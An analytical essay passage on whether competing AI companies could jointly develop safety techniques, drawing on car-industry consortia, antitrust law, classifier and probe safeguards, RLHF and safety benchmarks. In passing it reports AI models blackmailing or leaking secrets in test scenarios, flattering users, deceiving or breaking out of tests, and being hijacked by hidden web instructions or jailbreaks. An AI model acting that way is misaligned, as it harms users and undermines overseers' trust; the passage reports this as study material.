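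In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2025) examined the pattern of the changes. A model processes text through a sequence of layers. The weights in each layer form large tables, and any such table can be broken down into a set of directions, each with a strength. He and Cao found that post-training multiplied the strengths by nearly the same factor in every layer, which would be unexpected if it had added a separate part to the model.

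Some evidence suggests that the safety part might be separable. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning small open models changed the information each layer held about the task mostly in the later layers, with the largest changes in roughly the last tenth. If safety training has a similar effect, a developer might hope to treat the last few layers as the safety part.

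The late layers may depend on the earlier ones, which training has also changed. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) proposes testing this by putting the trained model's late layers on top of the original model's early layers and seeing whether the new behavior survives. If it disappears, the late layers needed the changed early layers to prepare their input. Even a successful transplant would be of little use to a consortium, because it combines two versions of the same model. Rival companies' models differ in size and in what their internal numbers represent, so one company's late layers would not work in another's model.

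A consortium could instead share the recipe, which consists of the example requests, the good answers and the scoring rules. Each partner would apply it to its own model and get a somewhat different result. But the agreement would be harder to keep narrow than one about seat belts. If the recipe worked on one model and failed on another, the partners could explain the difference only by examining how each company had trained its model, which is what they most want to keep from each other.

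### Filters and monitors around the model

Developers also put safeguards outside the weights, in filters and monitors that check a model's inputs and outputs. Most of the filters are classifiers, which are AI models too, usually smaller than the main one. Monitors can also check for misbehavior by the main model itself.

Anthropic's products show that classifiers can be separated from the model they protect. In June 2026 the company launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic describes Fable's classifiers as separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model answers instead, which at launch happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.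 Selected cyberdefenders got Mythos, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists a version with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, again described one model sold with two levels of protection.

A developer can also repair a classifier separately from the model. Fable 5's first biology classifier blocked almost everything to do with biology, including ordinary health questions. Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts, used the new rules to produce training data and retrained the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent.

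These safeguards reduce performance somewhat. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding ability. The gap probably arises because a less capable model took over whenever the safeguards were triggered.

The classifiers grew out of research that Anthropic published in January 2025 as *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma and colleagues. The developer first writes a "constitution," a plain-language list of what the model may help with, such as college chemistry homework, and what it may not, such as making chemical weapons. An AI model then writes many artificial examples on both sides of each rule, and the developer trains one classifier on them for users' messages and another for the model's replies. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal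 rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model, a large expense for a company with millions of users.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both costs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first used a single classifier that read each reply together with the request that prompted it. It caught more than the earlier pair but cost about 50 percent more. They then added a small classifier that read everything and passed about 10 percent of the traffic to a larger one. The small one cost about a third as much to run, so the two together cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the large one on everything. With a newer model and more efficient software, the total cost fell by a factor of 5.4.

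The small classifier accounted for more than three quarters of the remaining extra computing, so Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe. A probe is a short formula that takes a weighted sum of the main model's internal numbers while the model is writing and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The main model already calculates those numbers, so the probe needs almost no extra computing. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing for the finished system at about 1 percent. The system refused about 5 harmless queries in 10,000, compared with 38 for the first version.

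The probe makes the safeguard cheaper but harder to separate from the model. It has one coefficient for each internal number of one particular model, and those coefficients would not work in a rival's model. Anthropic could give Google a method for training probes but not a probe that works on Google's models. Driver assistance involves a similar tradeoff, where using one camera for several jobs saves money but ties the safety function to the rest of the car. AI companies have an equally strong reason to accept this tradeoff. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), Claude Opus 5 also runs a probe on every request.

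Classifiers that stay outside the model remain easy to share. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents one whose weights anyone can download and put in front of their own model. Its developers fixed the constitution before generating any training examples, and made each rule cover both the harmful behavior to block and the legitimate uses to preserve, such as journalism, victim support and legal discussion. CAMP similarly included tests in which a warning should not go off. Such a constitution is probably the most natural thing for AI companies to write together, because it specifies what to block and what to allow while leaving each company to build its own classifier.

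The companies have independently arrived at similar designs. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for running language models, compares how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI screen their traffic. OpenAI's protection against biological misuse of its GPT-5 thinking models also has two stages, a fast classifier that identifies the topic and a reasoning model that determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI has since added monitoring for misaligned behavior whenever its Astra model uses tools for outside customers, and it says this monitoring takes significant computing. Because these rivals are paying separately for similar work, they have an obvious reason to share some of the cost.

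Classifiers suit only some safety problems, however. A filter can detect instructions for making a nerve agent because the danger is visible in the text. Lies are harder to detect because that requires checking the text against the truth, and a filter cannot improve the main model's judgment in a long task. Honesty and good judgment have to come from training the main model.

Outside safeguards such as classifiers also can't be enforced on open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that users can cheaply train them away. Even an excellent classifier from a consortium would therefore protect only the models that companies run on their own servers, or that others choose to run with the classifier switched on.

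### Automated driving and the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium

The car industry also has a product whose safety part nobody can separate from the rest, the driverless car. It has to notice a cyclist, predict where the cyclist will go and choose a path around them. The software that does this safely is the same software that drives the car, and it is what the company sells.

General Motors, Ford, Toyota and the engineering society SAE International nevertheless set up a consortium for driverless cars in April 2019. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) planned to start with data sharing, how the cars interact with other road users, and guidelines for safe testing, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Volkswagen, Daimler, Honda and Uber's self-driving unit soon joined, and the driverless-vehicle companies Torc Robotics and Zoox followed in 2023, according to AVSC's *Consortium Works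 to Advance Safer Testing, Development, and Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (2023).

The consortium's main public product is a series of "best practices" that anyone can download for free. It had published 13 by March 2024, according to SAE Update's *Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium navigates the future* (2024). The first covered how to select, train and supervise the human drivers who sit in test vehicles. Others cover passengers who want to interrupt a trip in an emergency, remote staff who advise a car when it can't work out how to proceed, and the data companies should collect. A guide for firefighters, police and ambulance crews builds on earlier work by CAMP. A 2024 AVSC document lists the safety topics a company should explain to the public.

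Nearly all of these subjects concern how the car interacts with a test driver, a passenger or a firefighter, and have little to do with how it should drive. AVSC says its members agree on why a topic matters and what to recommend, and each developer decides how to carry out the recommendation. Every member must also approve a document before it is published, so any company can veto a recommendation that would expose its methods or favor a rival's.

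This work is still useful, because firefighters should not have to learn a different procedure for every brand of robotaxi, and a small group can agree on one faster than a large standards committee. According to SAE Update, people in more than 30 countries had downloaded the documents over 10,000 times by March 2023, though downloads do not show that anyone changed a car. According to AVSC's *Who We Are*, members also promise to share lessons learned with each other in private, but outsiders cannot tell how much they reveal.

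Records of crashes and near misses would be more valuable, but driverless-car companies seldom share them. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve employees who work with these records at such companies, and the employees gave two main reasons. The records contain knowledge about the machine-learning systems that the company uses to improve its driving, so they are expensive to produce and awkward to share even between teams in the same company. The employees also regarded safety knowledge as a private advantage over competitors. Better tools for exchanging data would not change that, since the companies lack a motive to use them. Regulation adds little pressure, because the required reports often leave out the details an engineer would need.

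Sandhaus and colleagues' sample of twelve people is too small to represent the industry, and they did not set out to study AVSC. But their explanation fits the difference between AVSC and PARTS, the pool through which ordinary carmakers share vehicle data. Telling MITRE which cars have automatic braking reveals almost nothing about how the braking works, whereas rivals could use a driverless-car company's recordings of near misses to train their own systems.

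The safety that developers train into an AI model is much more like the safety of a driverless car than like a seat belt. If the comparison holds, AI companies will easily agree on practices surrounding the product, such as how to supervise testers, what to tell the public after an incident, and when a person should be able to stop an AI agent. They will be much slower to share transcripts of their models deceiving someone or breaking out of a test. Those transcripts are the closest AI equivalent of near-miss recordings, and a rival could use them to learn how the developer trains its models or to train its own.

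Sandhaus and colleagues suggest a way around this for cars. Companies could build a shared virtual platform of crash-prone road situations without revealing the software they use to handle them. AI companies could likewise reduce a transcript to the situation that caused the problem, so that each partner could recreate it and test its own model on it. This would lose some detail, but it would produce an evaluation, which rivals can exchange much more easily than a training method.

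AI companies have been more open about their misuse filters than the driverless-car comparison would predict. Anthropic published the design of its classifiers, including how it trained the probes, although competitors could copy both. The likely reason is that publishing a filter gives away little competitive advantage. Hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because it refuses to help with nerve agents, and some customers leave when it refuses too much.

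## When a safety technique also makes the product better

A company gives up little competitive advantage by publishing the design of its misuse filter, because the filter wins it few customers, but some other safety methods win many. A dual-use safety technique is a method that researchers developed to make an AI model safer and that also makes the model more capable or easier to sell. CAMP's members seldom had to deal with such techniques.

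A safety technique can be dual-use, meaning it also makes the product better, without being inseparable from the product, and it can be inseparable without being dual-use. Buyers pay extra for a blind-spot warning, which is separate from the rest of the car, but few ask about a hood that bends to protect a pedestrian's head, which is part of the car's body. The two properties are easy to confuse in AI because training on human feedback, the best-known dual-use technique, also changes the whole model.

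| | Does little to sell the product | Helps to sell the product |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | Cars: a steel bar on a truck trailer that stops cars from sliding underneath. AI: a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents | Cars: an optional blind-spot warning. AI: a filter that stops hidden instructions on a web page from hijacking a customer's AI agent |
| Inseparable | Cars: a hood shaped to injure pedestrians less. AI: training data without hacking material | Cars: the software that steers a driverless car. AI: training on human feedback |

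Most of the examples on the right protect or please the buyer, while those on the left protect somebody else. This distinction is a rough but fair guide to which safety work rivals will be willing to share. There are exceptions, since a school may well pay for a chatbot that refuses more.

### Human feedback, from video games to chatbots

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it a score, called a reward, for what it does. The method works well when someone can write the scoring rule down, as in a video game. It works badly for a task like cleaning a table, where any simple rule leaves out things people care about and the system may find a way to score well while doing the job badly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, linked this difficulty to the worry that powerful AI systems would pursue goals that differ from ours.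 Their answer was to let the system learn the scoring rule from people's choices:

1. The system acts, and the researchers cut its behavior into clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. A second program, the reward predictor, learns to give scores that agree with the person's choices.
4. The system trains to earn the highest predicted score, which produces new clips for people to compare.

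The reward predictor turns scores into a forecast of what the person will choose:

probability of choosing A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If the two clips have equal scores, the forecast chance that a person will choose clip A is 50 percent. It rises to about 73 percent if A is ahead by one point and about 88 percent if A is ahead by two. When people keep choosing clips with low forecasts, training adjusts the scores until the forecasts fit their choices.

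"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes a system that needed human judgments on less than 1 percent of its actions. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of a person's time. The work did not look like a product. It was itself joint safety research, since most of the researchers worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, which now compete fiercely.

Five years later, OpenAI applied the same idea to GPT-3, a language model trained only to continue text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to teach the model to follow instructions. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to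 predict the rankings from about 33,000 prompts. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training adjusted the language model's weights to raise the scores.

OpenAI named the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 got a prompt containing worked examples. The comparison favors the method a little, because GPT-3 had never learned to answer requests and the test prompts came from OpenAI's own customers, though those were the people OpenAI wanted to please. The last training step, which needed the most computing, used less than 2 percent as much as GPT-3's training had. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the method helped users more than making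 the model 100 times larger.

The safety results were less impressive. On tasks such as summarizing, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers when prompted to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of bias. When told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than a GPT-3 of the same size. The training taught the model to do what the user wanted, which improves safety only when the user wants something harmless.

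Ouyang and colleagues also discussed the "alignment tax," the performance that a developer gives up to make a model behave better. Their first models did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including translation and reading comprehension, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing in some ordinary next-word training. They warned that developers might not adopt a method with a high alignment tax. If that is right, the safety techniques AI companies use will tend to be those that sacrifice little performance or help sales, and a list of them will make techniques that also improve the product look more common than they are among safety ideas in general.

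Other researchers soon saw the method's commercial value. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post written shortly after the paper, advised even people who cared only about capabilities to take an interest, because the method let a model match one about 100 times larger. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and by one estimate had 100 million monthly users two months later. Chatbot developers now routinely train their models on human preferences.

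People dispute how much of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an online debate about a post by Christiano, one critic argued that the method was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's effect was comparable to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that the free and convenient chat window mattered more, that the underlying model had also improved, and that imitating good conversations would have worked nearly as well. Critics pointed to an early Microsoft chatbot, apparently built without the full method, that behaved too badly to sell. But they were guessing about how Microsoft trained it, so the size of the effect remains unclear. The size hardly matters for joint research, because Christiano agreed that the method was becoming more important to companies' profits.

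Suppose that OpenAI and DeepMind had set up a safety consortium in 2017, with training AI with human feedback as its first project. The early experiments involved video games and simulated backflips, so a lawyer would have called the work precompetitive. By 2022 the consortium would have been developing a central part of its members' main product.

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on the company's stress test for factual mistakes, false claims fell to 8.3 percent from 23.4 percent for its predecessor, Kimi K3. The prompts were deliberately hard, so the figures don't describe everyday use. Safety researchers want models that don't make things up, and so does a bank that uses a model to read its accounts. According to Maier (2026),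 in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company announced the result alongside gains in coding and finance, and the only cause its announcement supports is more and better reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. This suggests that ordinary product training can also produce what looks like a safety result.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

If more capable models score higher on safety tests anyway, a company can build a bigger model and announce progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measures how often this could happen. It collects scores for 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. It then uses principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the tests on which the models differ most. That combination captures about 71 percent of the variation in scores, and each model's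 value on it is its capability score.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, zero means no relation, and minus 100 percent means the reverse order. They flipped some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average, and the researchers treated anything under 40 percent as low.

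| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| Recognizing what is ethical in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer, in a set of 80 test conversations | 78.7% |
| Winning users' votes against other chatbots | 62.1% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
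| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) written by people | −31.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on roughly half of the tests closely tracked capability. Scores rose with capability on tests of what a model knows or how much people like its answers, but mostly did not on tests of how a model tends to behave. More capable models flattered users more and knew more about weapons.

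The choice of measurement can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if events it gives a 70 percent probability happen 70 percent of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy because it rewards correct predictions as well as calibration. A second score, which measures only the gap between confidence and results, had a correlation of 20.1 percent. A consortium that used the Brier score to compare its members' models would largely be comparing their accuracy, and might not realize it.

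The study compares different models and shows that some safety scores rise with capability. It does not show that a method for raising those scores would make a model more capable. That inference is easier for tests based on people's preferences, though, because a method that wins more votes from users has by definition improved the product.

The 26 models are now old, but later work has mostly found the same split, most clearly for honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by comparing what a model states under pressure with what it otherwise appears to believe. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3 percent) but less honest (−59.9 percent). An honesty project that measured correct answers would therefore be product research. To work on a problem that more computing had not solved, it could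 measure lying under pressure.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, also show little sign that more capable models are safer. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' general knowledge with their behavior in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Models that knew more were better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60, on a scale from −1 to 1) but somewhat more likely to blackmail or leak (−0.44 for safety). Across a wider set of 40 models, the correlation with safety was −0.16, close to no relation. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' popularity with users and their safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which covers 40 tests, reports that several found more capable models easier to attack or more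 prone to misbehave on their own, though it calls this evidence preliminary.

The newest models still seem to follow the pattern. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models handle human-rights problems in people's lives. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score of the 15 models, 1.06 points above Kimi K2.6, but was barely safer than Kimi K2.6.

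Even when ability and safety are correlated, something else can be the cause. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where a model scored higher on general knowledge (a correlation of −0.47). Removing each model's average and each language's average shrank the correlation to −0.03, so a given model was hardly any safer in the languages it knew best.

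After adjusting for models' general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in the blackmail and leaking results, and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Only seven companies had enough models to compare, so the exact shares may change. But companies with equally knowledgeable models are getting quite different safety results, which suggests that some of them know or do something useful that they could share with the others through a consortium.

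### Removing hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Safety techniques often improve a model when they help it do what its user wants, but much less often when they protect other people from the user. Moonshot has published an unusually clean measurement of one technique of the second kind.

Kimi K3.1 Pro got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, though Moonshot had not set out to teach it this. Maier explains that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so Moonshot removed the security material at both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

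It then tested a version with the cuts and a version without them. Each received the source code and compiled copy of a real program, such as the Linux kernel, with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. Each had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version, which had the cuts, solved 81 percent, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent.

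The cuts undid only about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3, which had scored 33.3 percent. But they put Kimi K3.1 Pro behind a rival open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which scored 85.7 percent on the same test and which Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten before the cuts. Some customers want this skill for good reasons, since security teams look for flaws in order to fix them. But the product did not suffer much overall. The released model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the coding test, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5.

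Research into making such cuts more precisely would suit a consortium well. Every developer that releases open weights could use a method that removes more of a model's hacking skill and less of its other abilities, and few customers would switch chatbots because of it. An agreement that every member will make the cuts is legally riskier, as is an agreement to use any other technique that makes the product worse. A court might see rivals agreeing to sell a weaker product, which is close to an output restriction, even if their motives were good.

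### The battery consortium

The strongest objection to this argument is that carmakers have also researched competitive technology together. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler founded the United States Advanced Battery Consortium, now part of USCAR, in 1991 to develop batteries for electric cars. The federal government agreed to pay about half the cost of the first program, which was roughly $260 million.

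The battery largely determines an electric car's range and price, so probably no part does more to sell one. Rival carmakers have still worked on batteries together for more than thirty years, so a technique's commercial value alone can't rule out joint research on it.

Antitrust law supports the objection too. Under the rule of reason, a better or cheaper product is one of the easiest competitive benefits for a court to count. Felstead quotes a European Union regulation which states that joint research can bring consumers new or improved products sooner or at lower prices. A technique that only protects strangers offers less of this benefit, so dual use may make a safety project easier to defend in this respect.

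The battery consortium avoided some of the usual trouble because of how it was set up. The carmakers agreed on targets, such as how much energy a kilogram of battery should store, and on how to test whether a battery met them. They then paid outside companies to develop the batteries. Each carmaker still had to design its own car around the batteries, and it did not need to reveal how.

The timing also helped. In 1991 there was hardly any market for electric cars, so a good battery could bring all three companies new customers. The year before, California had adopted a rule that would require large carmakers to sell some zero-emission cars, so all three had to solve the same problem by a deadline.

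A frontier developer that improves its training on human feedback, by contrast, does the work itself, on its own model, and puts the result into a product it already sells in competition with the others. The closest equivalent to an outside battery company is a firm that supplies human raters, such as Upwork or Scale AI, which Ouyang and colleagues used to hire their contractors. A consortium could pay such a firm to build a large set of situations that tempt a model to lie, with careful judgments of the answers, and each member could train on it privately. That would copy the battery consortium fairly closely, but it would not cover the training recipe, which corresponds to designing the car.

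### Sharing results that are worth money

Companies can therefore still research dual-use techniques jointly, but dual use changes what they want from the research and what an antitrust agency will look for. To see the difference in motive, suppose that four companies each need a misuse filter that costs $10 million to develop and wins no sales. If they split the cost of developing one filter, each pays $2.5 million and saves $7.5 million, so all four have a good reason to join.

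Now suppose the project is a training method that costs the same to develop, and a company with sole use of it can take $30 million of business from the other three. A company that expects to develop it first stands to net $20 million by working alone, more than the $7.5 million it would save by sharing. It will either stay out of the consortium or join and keep its best people on its own projects. The gain from working alone also depends on how long the company can keep the method to itself, which in AI may not be long.

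If all four companies develop the method separately, each spends $10 million and none gains business from the others, so they would have been better off sharing. But antitrust agencies worry about this situation because the companies would save money by ending a race that benefits their customers. If each separate project had an independent 30 percent chance of finding a good method, there would be about a 76 percent chance that at least one of the four succeeded. A single joint project would have to be far more likely to succeed than any of the separate ones to match that. Pooling is much less of a concern for a crash-test dummy or a set of evaluations, since four incompatible versions would be a nuisance to everybody.

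The second worry is what the partners would learn about each other. Comparing training recipes would show how many raters each company hired and what it plans to train next. Current prompt data would also show a rival what the other company's customers use the product for. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, reported that 45.6 percent of the requests in their data asked the model to write something and 12.4 percent were open questions. The NCRPA limits exchanges of business information to what the research reasonably requires, and it is hard to say how much of this qualifies.

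Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, asks the antitrust agencies to presume that joint AI research is lawful if it stays within research, testing and development before commercial release and leaves the partners free to compete afterward. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, recommends safeguards such as independent administrators, aggregated data and controlled access, much like those MITRE provides for carmakers' data. These safeguards work well for data but less well for the know-how that engineers retain after a year on the same project.

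Felstead's list of ways for AI companies to cooperate includes exchanging "alignment methods, evaluation metrics, and best practices" as a single item, but sharing methods and sharing metrics have quite different commercial effects. A rival can use a shared evaluation to measure a problem, but it can use a shared alignment method to improve its product if the method resembles human feedback. Felstead expects that companies would still compete on their particular strengths. That seems right if they share evaluations, but more doubtful if they share the training methods that produce those strengths.

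Calling a project safety research can also hide its purpose. Ren and colleagues describe work accepted as safety research mainly because a safety team published it, although it would pass as ordinary capability research if another team had. In a consortium, the same habit could let companies develop products together under a label nobody wants to challenge. This could happen without bad faith, since the people who worked on human feedback sincerely meant it as safety research. Abbott supports collaboration on AI safety only if safety is not a pretext for forming a cartel or shutting out rivals, so agencies need some way to tell whether it is.

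A consortium could follow Ren and colleagues' advice and publish how closely each safety test tracks capability. This check would favor a project on resisting jailbreaks over one on winning users' votes, because scores on the latter track capability more closely. The check needs many models. Wang and colleagues found, with seven models, what looked like a strong trade-off between two safety tests (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (+0.02). A consortium with four or five members would have to include outsiders' models to get a reliable answer.

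Moonshot's experiment offers a more direct way to check a particular technique. A member could train one version of a model with the technique and one without it, then have an outside tester run both on safety tests and on the tests that customers care about. If the technique raises both sets of scores, the project has become product development, even if it began as safety research. The members would have to repeat the test as the technique matured, because an early test can miss commercial value. In 2017, when researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot to do backflips, the test would have shown no benefit to customers.

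## How fast a result reaches competitors

A company that develops a valuable method alone profits from it only until its rivals have it too, a period called its lead time. The earlier example of a training method worth $30 million ignored lead time, but a company that keeps a method to itself for ten years will earn far more from it than one whose rivals catch up in a month. Lead times are much shorter in AI than in cars, which makes a consortium harder to run but also gives companies less reason to keep their research secret.

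### From the first tests to a federal deadline

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which studies insurance claims, tracks when safety features appear on new cars and predicts when most cars on the road will have them. Its *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) covers warnings and automatic braking. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) traces the legal history of the federal braking standard. The dates below come from these two sources and CAMP's own reports.

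| Date | Event | Years since CAMP began |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Ford and General Motors found CAMP | 0 |
| August 1999 | CAMP's first tests for collision warnings | 4 |
| Model year 2000 | First cars with front crash prevention (a warning, automatic braking or both) | 5 |
| Model year 2006 | First cars with automatic emergency braking | 11 |
| August 2010 | CAMP finishes its project on tests for automatic braking | 15 |
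| November 2021 | Congress orders a federal standard | 26 |
| May 2024 | NHTSA issues the standard | 29 |
| September 2029 | Current deadline for major carmakers | 34 |
| September 2031 | Deadline that NHTSA proposed in November 2026 | 36 |
| 2045 | Predicted date for automatic braking on 95 percent of registered vehicles | 50 |

The 2031 deadline is not final, because the public has 60 days to comment on it. NHTSA wants the extra two years because the technology has not progressed as much as the agency expected, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The carmakers' trade association also challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and Harris and colleagues report that the case has been on hold since the following month.

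These dates make the industry look slower than it was. Automatic braking is already standard on almost all new light vehicles, and the federal standard mainly requires it to work better. But competitors took years to catch up with the first carmakers to sell it. In model year 2015, nine years after the first cars with automatic braking, 39 percent of model lines offered it, 6 percent as standard and 33 percent as an option. By model year 2023, the total was 88 percent.

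The technology takes even longer to reach most drivers, because people keep their cars for years. The average passenger vehicle in the United States is 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council. In 2023, automatic braking was standard on 78 percent of new model lines but was on only about 28 percent of registered vehicles. HLDI predicted that more than half of registered vehicles would have it in 2028, 22 years after the first car did. HLDI's 2025 update, which the National Safety Council summarizes, predicts 55 percent by 2029.

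A legal requirement doesn't speed up the spread of a safety feature much. The United States has required electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, on every new light vehicle since September 2011. The Highway Loss Data Institute doesn't expect it to be available on 95 percent of registered vehicles until 2034.

AI companies can update their products much faster than carmakers can. When Anthropic retrained the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5, its customers did not have to buy anything, because the model runs on servers that Anthropic controls. A safety technique from an AI consortium could therefore start protecting people within weeks. Open-weight models are an exception, because people who have downloaded one can keep using the old version forever.

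### How training methods spread between AI companies

Training on human feedback took years to get from the laboratory to a product. A paper that used it to teach a simulated robot to do backflips came out in June 2017, and OpenAI's InstructGPT paper followed 57 months later, in March 2022. The method then spread quickly to competing products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic released its first Claude model four months later, in March 2023, and Meta released Llama 2 in July, eight months after ChatGPT, with a chat version trained on human feedback that anyone could download.

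These rivals already had some of the relevant knowledge when ChatGPT appeared. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, later helped found Anthropic and took their knowledge with them. Employees also move between carmakers, but a carmaker has to wait for a car's next redesign to use what a new hire knows, while an AI company can use a new training method in its next model.

The second example is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. The model makes many attempts at a problem with a known answer, such as a mathematics question. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The company described the method only in general terms and hid the model's full reasoning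 from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

Four months after o1-preview came out, DeepSeek released a capable reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, along with its weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that models from three more Chinese developers had roughly matched DeepSeek's within 11 months of o1-preview's release.

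The same analysis found that none of these open models had caught up with OpenAI's o1 on the tasks it examined, so rivals had the method after four months but still lacked equally good results after 11. A company's lead also depends on its data, computing power and experience, so a consortium that shared only methods would leave much of that lead intact.

### The gap between closed and open-weight models

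Outsiders can't tell when most training methods spread between companies, because closed developers rarely say what they use. Researchers can, however, measure how long open-weight models take to match the scores of closed ones. The most recent estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first public closed model that scored at least as well on a combined index of tests and counts the days between the two.

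On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates of the gap in general ability are similar. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. By this estimate, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones.

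The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to be longer in hacking skill. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of these skills matches the score closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten in 2025.

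The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. The private benchmarks are probably the fairer comparison, because developers may have trained on the public questions. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* judges the models of each era by the tests that mattered at the time.

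These figures are a rough guide to lead times among frontier developers. A rival can match a score with a different method, and closed developers may have had their best models for months before releasing them, which would make the true gap longer. The leading closed companies may also catch up with each other sooner than open-weight developers catch up with them. But even ten months is short compared with the nine years that most car model lines went without automatic braking.

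### How distillation shortens the gap

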